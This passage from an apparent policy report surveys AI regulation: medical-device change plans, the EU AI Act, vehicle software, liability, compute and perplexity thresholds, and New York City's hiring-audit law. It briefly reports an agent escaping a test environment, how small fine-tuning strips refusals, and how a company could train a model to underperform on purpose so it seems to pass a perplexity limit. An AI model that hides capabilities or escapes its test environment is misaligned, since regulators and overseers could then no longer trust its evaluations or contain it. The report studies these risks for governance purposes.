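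Most manufacturers do not use a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025. These total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found across all three years, so the studies must have counted differently. FDA's records may partly explain the difference, because the radiology study found discrepancies between the agency's public database and its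 device summaries for 9 of 34 devices.

The radiology reviewers also found that the public summaries left out continuous monitoring and the thresholds that would trigger retraining, so a hospital cannot tell from a summary how far performance has to fall before the manufacturer retrains the model. Dabek and colleagues think that unidentified barriers keep the number of plans low. The number may also be low partly because companies that rarely retrain their models have little use for a plan.

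### When someone else changes the model

A plan assumes that the manufacturer decides when its product changes. That assumption is weaker for a device built on another company's language model, which that company may update on its own schedule. FDA raised the problem in a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product in any case, and FDA asked whether contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect updates. A contract that fixed the model version for a year, for example, would let the manufacturer plan for the next update.

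Performance can also drift without anyone making a distinct change. Under FDA's current quality rules, the trigger for new tests after release is a change in design, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The discussion paper suggests repeating the tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the output. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Comments closed on 19 October, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

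Manufacturers may also use one language model to grade another's answers and choose the update with the best grades. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) finds that FDA has not said what evidence such an update needs, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each one. The proposal seems sensible because a model trained to satisfy an automated grader can learn the grader's mistakes.

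### What counts as a new product under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are exempt if the provider described them in advance in its technical documentation. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) finds much the same procedure in American and European rules.

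The main difference is that FDA reviews every plan it authorises, while many providers under the AI Act assess their own systems. An outside body would usually examine a medical scan reader, however. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act also leaves open how detailed the plan must be. One provider might give minimum performance levels, data sources and a timetable, and another might write only that it will retrain the model to maintain or improve accuracy. If assessors accept the vaguer version, the provider can make almost any change without a new assessment.

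The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that, for a regularly retrained system, this figure should describe the whole training recipe, because a test of one finished model does not show how accurate the next will be. Suppose a company runs the same recipe ten times and gets sensitivities between 88 and 94 per cent. If it publishes the best result, the next version will probably be less sensitive than customers expect. The Act does not prescribe how to measure accuracy, so a provider could still publish the best result.

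Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. If a scan reader misses a tumour, the patient may not have a biopsy, and the hospital's records will show a healthy person until symptoms appear. Retraining the model on these records teaches it to repeat the mistake. If the test data come from the same records, the miss counts as a correct answer, so the test will not reveal the problem. The article requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of such biased outputs or reduce it as far as possible. In practice, someone has to follow up a sample of the patients the software has cleared.

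A customer, such as a hospital, that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's legal duties. The original provider must share information about the system's known limitations. Most systems already on sale when the high-risk rules begin will fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. This spares existing users some disruption but gives companies a reason to leave old products unchanged.

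The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models set a numerical test for modifications. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third as many arithmetic operations as training the original did. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. The company's duties as a provider cover only its modification.

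The test is easy to apply and spares the thousands of businesses that adapt a model slightly for their own use, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A small amount of extra training, using far less than a third of the original compute, can remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A company that did this would not become a provider under the test, although a customer might reasonably regard the result as a different product.

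### Cars that change overnight

Car makers already send new software to vehicles they have sold. In most countries outside North America, an authority approves a type of vehicle, and the manufacturer can then sell any number of cars that match it. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, adapts this system to software updates. The manufacturer must first show that it has a reliable process for managing updates. It must then check whether each update affects anything the authority approved, such as the brakes or steering. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before sending the update. Inspectors can use an identification number to check whether a car is running approved software.

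UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It includes a model of a competent and careful human driver, against which testers can compare the system's behaviour. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, mention that this might help with a shortage of data, because automated cars would take an enormous amount of time to drive enough miles for an accurate comparison with human accident rates. They also note that drivers differ a good deal by age, experience and country. The model also stays the same when the system changes, so each new version faces the same standard.

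These UN regulations set conditions for approval and leave national law to determine who is responsible for a crash. In Arizona in 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. Thieme and colleagues recount that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not predict her path correctly, while the person behind the wheel was looking at her phone. Uber had designed the system to rely on that person's attention. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

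The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires each vehicle that the government has authorised as self-driving to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is answerable for how the vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most offences arising from the driving, but must take over when the vehicle properly signals the need to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Vehicles that travel with nobody in charge need a licensed operator. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

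The government must set safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a vehicle stops meeting the conditions for authorisation, ministers can restrict, suspend or withdraw that authorisation without having to show that a particular update was to blame. This matters because problems can arise even in the conditions a system was designed for. Thieme and colleagues describe how, in June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours. Nobody was hurt, so a rule based only on injuries would not have covered the incident.

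An earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim first and then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The insurer may refuse or reduce a policyholder's own claim if the accident happened because he failed to install an update that he knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. This seems fair only if the manufacturer has clearly explained why the update is needed.

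### Paying for harm from an updated product

The EU has rewritten its general law on defective products with changing software in mind. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. When judges decide whether a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, they must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features".

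Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first put the product into circulation. Someone harmed by the fifth version of a program might therefore lose their case because the first version was not defective. Manufacturers can no longer use this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer.

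This closes much of the gap in compensation that Matthias and Scherer feared. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Victims still have to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. But in most member states a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which leaves much room for dispute when nobody fully understands the model.

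The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, and only individuals can claim. A person whom a learning system wrongly rejects for a job has suffered none of these. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 partly for such cases. It would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some circumstances courts would have presumed that a company's breach of its duties caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The rejected applicant must therefore rely on data protection law, discrimination law and the ordinary fault rules of each country.

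### An agent that nobody retrains

These rules are easiest to apply when a company releases a new version, but an agent can change without one. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to arrange follow-up appointments after chest scans, and the parameters of its underlying language model never change. In March, a radiologist tells the agent that one patient with a very small nodule needs no further scan. The agent saves this as a general rule, and from April it stops booking follow-ups for anyone with a small nodule. In May, the hospital connects the agent to its operating schedule so that it can also book biopsies.

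A predetermined change control plan could cover the May change, if the manufacturer had listed the new connection and a way to test it. The April change is much harder to plan for, since nobody can list every note an agent might write. FDA wants planned changes to be specific and testable, so *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) is too hopeful about agents with free-form memory when it describes these plans as the decisive American instrument for adaptive medical systems. The agency does suggest that manufacturers set boundaries for automatic updates, and a plan could, for example, stop the agent from applying a note about one patient to another. FDA has not proposed separate rules for agents, though it has asked whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. Some agents, such as one that only books appointments, may well not count as medical devices.

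The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification does not depend on retraining. If the agent is a high-risk system, the hospital may well have changed its intended purpose by letting it book biopsies, and so become its provider. The saved note is a more doubtful case, because the manufacturer could argue that it planned for the agent to have a memory and that writing notes is therefore part of normal use. A patient's lawyer could answer that the manufacturer never planned for the agent to stop booking scans. The one-third test for general-purpose models does not settle either case, because neither change used any training compute.

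A check of software versions, as in UN Regulation 156, would also find nothing wrong. The British approach to cars would work better because it holds a company responsible for how the vehicle drives, whatever the cause. A regulator could likewise hold one company responsible for the appointment agent, and suspend the agent's use if it performed worse than a careful clerk. There is no equally clear standard for an agent that does tasks as different as booking flights and writing software.

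If a patient's cancer went unnoticed because the agent had cancelled her scan, the Product Liability Directive might help her. A court would consider the agent's ability to learn when deciding whether it was defective. Much would depend on who controlled the agent's memory. If the manufacturer hosted the memory, it would probably fail if it argued that the product had been safe on the day of sale. If the hospital ran the agent on its own computers and connected tools of its own choice, the manufacturer would have a better defence, and the patient might have to sue the hospital for negligence. She would also need to know what the agent's notes contained in April, which would be impossible if the agent had since overwritten them.

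Thieme and colleagues report that experts at earlier workshops wanted continuous verification for systems that teach themselves. The hospital could use a simple version for the appointment agent. It could keep dated copies of the agent's notes and a list of its tools, and once a month run a copy of the agent, with its current notes, on a hundred invented patients. If ten of these patients had small nodules and the copy booked no follow-ups for them, the staff would discover the April error within weeks.

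## What goes wrong when rules outrun technical knowledge?

Several duties in AI law depend on tests that nobody has devised. By contrast, a hospital can test an appointment-booking agent on a hundred fictional patients because it knows what a correct booking looks like.

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared what the EU's AI Act, two American documents and two Chinese regulations required with what AI research could deliver. Many of the methods the texts relied on were immature or did not exist, and the paper used this gap to argue that researchers and governments should work more closely together. The American documents were the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was never binding, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Chinese regulations covered recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the official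 term for deepfakes and similar content.

Reuel and colleagues wanted researchers to work on the missing tools, and governments to involve more technical people in writing and enforcing rules. They accepted that research cannot settle value judgments, such as whose idea of fairness a law should adopt. They also warned that companies have to pay for a registration or approval scheme even if it cannot detect unsafe products.

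### Four duties without the tools to meet them

The AI Act calls for the data behind a high-risk system to have "appropriate statistical properties" and for developers to pay attention to bias. Reuel and colleagues objected that there is no agreed technical definition of fairness. Suppose an employer needs licensed drivers, and 50 of 100 applicants from one town hold a licence but only 30 of 100 from another. A program that selects exactly the licensed applicants makes no mistakes, but it selects 50 people from the first town and 30 from the second. To select 40 from each, it would have to reject ten people with a licence from the first town and accept ten without one from the second. Each result is fair by one common definition and unfair by another. By 2026 the EU had mostly postponed the question by delaying the high-risk duties, and its committees had published no standard on bias.

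The EU and the Biden order both required companies to tell the government about training runs that used very large amounts of computing power. Reuel and colleagues pointed out that no method existed to verify whether someone was training a large model. The chips they mentioned, which would count or limit their own calculations, were only a proposal. The American requirement ended with the order. The European one is in force, and the Commission can now fine companies that break it, but it still depends largely on companies reporting themselves.

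The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art. But a review by Weidinger and colleagues, cited by Reuel and colleagues, found that many risks had no evaluation. Where evaluations did exist, it was often unclear whether they measured what they were supposed to. These tests still have no official standard, so companies rely on the code of practice. Running the tests safely is also difficult, as Anthropic found when a configuration error connected its cybersecurity exercises to the internet.

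China requires recommendation services to promote "mainstream values" and stop the spread of negative information, although no training method can guarantee a model's outputs and users can often get round the safeguards. Detecting AI-generated text, images and sound was similarly unreliable unless the maker had added a watermark. China's labelling rules of September 2025 are easier to meet, because a company knows what its own system has generated and can label it. They don't help much when someone using an open-weight model removes the labels.

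The same research group set out the remaining technical work in a longer agenda, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024).

### Too few engineers in government

A regulator also needs staff who can use the tools. According to American figures that Reuel and colleagues cite, fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went to work for the government, while more than 65 per cent joined companies and over 25 per cent stayed in universities. They acknowledge that there was little evidence on how well prepared governments were.

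The cited source for these figures dates from 2017, so they are a poor guide to hiring in 2026. They also count only the job people take after a doctorate, so they miss engineers who move into government later. Some governments have since recruited seriously. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and the United States, Japan and Canada announced similar bodies. Pay remains an obstacle because regulators usually cannot match what developers offer.

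Reuel and colleagues used the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can happen when a regulator misjudges a technology. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration had not fully understood the software's risks, and it avoided closer scrutiny because it was classified as low-risk. The AI Act similarly bases the amount of checking a system receives on its risk class.

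But the case only partly supports their argument. They also mention limited resources and industry pressure as causes, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. More engineers might have helped the agency ask better questions, but it would still have depended on Boeing to answer them honestly.

Governments that lack technical knowledge often rely on outsiders, such as private auditors and standards bodies. Reuel and colleagues thought there were too few qualified auditors, and noted that standards bodies depend mainly on experts from the industry concerned. This dependence matters more when a committee decides how much testing its members' employers must pay for than when it agrees on the shape of a plug, where every company benefits if devices work together.

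Courts need technical help too. Reuel and colleagues cite the proposed AI Liability Directive, under which someone would have had to judge whether a developer had ignored good practice and could have foreseen the harm. The Commission has dropped that proposal, but judges will face a similar question under the new Product Liability Directive whenever a manufacturer argues that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

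### Drawing a line with training compute

Lawmakers wanted to put extra duties on the most capable models before anyone had agreed how to measure capability. They used training compute as the measure, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents.

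For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

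A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes:

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is below the European line. A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, takes:

6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is nearly four times the European threshold but well below the 10<sup>26</sup> used in California and New York. In 2024, Meta published similar figures for two of its Llama 3 models. The smaller model would have to be trained on about 24 trillion tokens to cross the European threshold, and the larger on about 41 trillion to cross the Californian one.

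The measure is popular because a developer knows both numbers before training starts, and an official can check the multiplication without running the model. But it requires some care, because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, the correct figure for 15 trillion tokens is 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Counting all the parameters would give 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

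A more serious weakness is that training methods improve. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, a developer can match last year's 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the presumption no longer applies even though the new model is no safer than the old one.

Training compute also leaves out the work a model does while answering. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier laws largely assumed companies would improve models by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, just as they were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Running the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning where it used to write 100, each answer takes roughly a hundred times as much computation,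 and none of this counts towards the threshold.

Lawmakers anticipated some of these problems. In the EU, a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should be exempt from the extra duties, and the Commission can impose those duties on a model trained with less computation or change the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also count later training and the computation used to generate artificial training data. California likewise counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a numerical reward), and its technology department must review the definition every year. The Biden order set a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, on the view that a fairly small model could be dangerous in that field.

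With these adjustments, regulators could reasonably use training compute to decide which companies to question first, though it would be a poor measure of which models are safe.

### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI has suggested measuring the result of training rather than the effort. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki wanted developers to commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, backed the measure on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*.

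To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>) / n

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.77 and the perplexity about 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

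overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures for its models, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

If a developer finds a way to predict text more accurately with the same number of operations, perplexity falls while training compute stays the same. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity as a measure because much of AI's recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

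But perplexity does not measure what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz observed from OpenAI's graph that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) pointed out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

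In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held elsewhere, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether it would, especially if a cap led every developer to concentrate on methods it didn't restrict.

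In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised objections on 4 December to a limit on loss. He published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Lorica notes Anthropic's warning that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, despite that method's alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting period to find better ways to train.

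*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that companies could game a perplexity limit. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its measured perplexity would be infinite if one appeared in the test. An auditor would notice this at once, but a company could be more discreet. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.70, and the company trains it to give the correct token a probability of only 1 in 10,000 in 1 per cent of cases. The measured loss rises to about 0.79, so the model appears to comply with a minimum loss of 0.76.

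Larsen and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. Another problem they saw was that an honest company might change its training objective for good reasons and get a worse perplexity score as a side effect.

Comparing companies is also awkward because developers cut text into tokens in different ways, and the loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their scores are 0.80 and 1.00. Testers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test text. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in tokenization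 between its own models.

The build-up of unused methods is harder to deal with. If developers keep discovering better ways to train while a limit is in force, a company that breaks the limit, or a rival that steals the methods, could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still supported the proposal, preferably with limits on research into training methods too, because even a temporary delay would give people more time to prepare, and they thought companies could add other measures later. That seems right as long as nobody relies on perplexity alone, since they also considered it plausible that further training of existing models could produce a superhuman AI researcher.

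OpenAI has not yet turned its proposed limits on AI's intelligence into a workable rule. The company argues that cautious developers need shared limits so that they do not fall behind, and it says that its own pause in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, hurt its competitive position. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company's leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

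Still, critics found the main weaknesses within two weeks, while the measure was only a proposal. They could do so because OpenAI had published its data. Legislators rarely get as much information from a company they are about to regulate.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City required bias audits of automated hiring tools before anyone had settled how to carry them out. The council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

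For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked whether 391 employers had done this. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent). *New Research*, a summary by Consumer Reports, one of the organisations involved, concluded that the job seekers the law was meant to help could not be expected to find or use the published audits.

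The low numbers do not prove that 373 employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. If a recruiter gives equal weight to a computer's score and an interview, the tool is probably outside the law, even if the score decides who gets the job.

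Employers also make this judgement themselves, and they do not have to publish it. An applicant who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, said in an interview that employers had "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law applied to them, according to NYSSCPA, an association of New York accountants.

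The audits also had technical weaknesses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules did specify a measure, the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

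A vendor may pool data from several employers for its audit, and the city's worked example appears to merge everything before calculating the ratio. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that this blurs the differences between jobs. Invented figures show how much it can hide:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
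| Office job | 40 of 200 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs merged | 100 of 300 (33%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 1.05 |

Women do worse than men in each job but appear to do slightly better overall, because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get. An employer could publish the merged figure, follow the city's example correctly and still be using a biased tool.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. According to the Comptroller's announcement,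 which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing.

The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had technical staff who could have helped, but the department did not consult it when deciding on possible violations. The department also did not use its own enforcement workbook. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

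### Which failures could advice have prevented?

A statistician could have corrected the merged data before the city published its example. Researchers who study these programs know what access an audit requires, so they could have helped write clearer instructions for auditors. These changes would have made the published audits more informative, but would probably not have led many more employers to publish one.

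The narrow scope was mainly a political choice about how many employers the law should burden. Lawyers could see without an engineer's help that nobody outside a company can tell how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Researchers also had a chance to comment, and Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* dates from the second round of drafting. The law could have dealt with much of the problem simply by requiring every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it used no covered tool. Publishing neither would then have been a violation, which an official could detect without understanding the software.

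The misrouted calls and the decision not to consult the technology office were administrative failures. That decision also weakens the idea that hiring more experts is enough. The state's auditors found many of the missed problems by reading documents that the companies had already published.

The EU's standards committees included plenty of experts and still missed their deadlines. Better advice might have persuaded legislators to allow more time, but they also had political reasons to promise early dates. Advisers in 2024 could not have supplied reliable methods for evaluating models, because none existed. Parliament and the Council could only fund the research, wait for it, or write a duty that would become stricter as knowledge improved. They chose the last by requiring evaluations that reflect the state of the art. With this wording, they need not amend the law after each advance, but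 until a standard exists, a provider cannot be sure which tests will satisfy the Commission.

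## How have researchers taken part in writing rules?

Researchers have taken part in writing rules in very different ways. In 1975, biologists drew up the first safety rules for genetic engineering largely by themselves. More recently, governments in Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing have asked AI researchers for anything from ethical principles to the wording of commitments that companies sign. Statisticians could have improved the audits under New York City's hiring law, but only if someone had asked them in time and used their advice.

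### Asilomar

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from bacteria. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Berg also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. Fredrickson (1991) tells the story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, but he was not a neutral observer, because he ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for the guidelines that followed.

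By 1973, a newly isolated enzyme had made it much easier to cut DNA from different species and join the pieces into what biologists call recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy chose the biochemist Paul Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment, including any that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. It also asked the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and it called for an international meeting.

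About 150 people came to that meeting, held in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg chose whom to invite. About 90 were American, and nearly all were molecular biologists. A few lawyers spoke, and sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The discussion changed the text considerably. A panel on animal viruses first proposed letting most experiments go ahead under existing safety rules for cancer viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented because he wanted researchers to wait for safer vectors, the viruses or rings of DNA that carry a gene into a cell. Meanwhile, the British biologist Sydney Brenner argued for "biological containment", the use of organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A day later, the virus panel endorsed both biological containment and physical barriers for experiments that put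 DNA from viruses or animals into bacteria.

On the last morning, the organisers handed out a statement they had spent the night writing. Participants amended it until lunch, when Berg called a vote. Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it. The next day, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

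NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976 and did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. They govern all recombinant DNA work at institutions that receive federal money for it, according to *Pathogen Security*, and some other institutions follow them voluntarily. NIH could act quickly because it paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its funding. Governments have less of this power over frontier AI because companies fund most of the work.

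Critics object mainly to what the meeting left out. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* notes that the organisers excluded ethics and biosecurity from the agenda. Participants also did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, which later caused bitter disputes over genetically modified crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." A group of biologists called Science for the People had sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that on the day NIH issued its guidelines, the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT.

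The organisers argue that a wider agenda would have produced no agreement. Many of them returned to Asilomar 25 years later, along with historians, ethicists and officials. The consensus was that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because it kept to safety, according to one of the four non-scientists at that meeting in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). This is plausible for a question such as how to stop a bacterium from escaping, but it doesn't justify letting the same people decide whether farmers should plant engineered crops.

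Even on safety, Berg's list included too few specialists in infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience of handling dangerous germs, and they admitted that they had too little. In 1977, scientists at another conference concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become dangerous. If more specialists had been at Asilomar, the participants might have reached that conclusion two years earlier and written looser rules.

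### The EU's expert group on AI

In 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. The members could decide the content of the guidelines, which would not be binding.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, set out to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. The final guidelines of April 2019 used neither the term "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and described the proposed bans as concerns.

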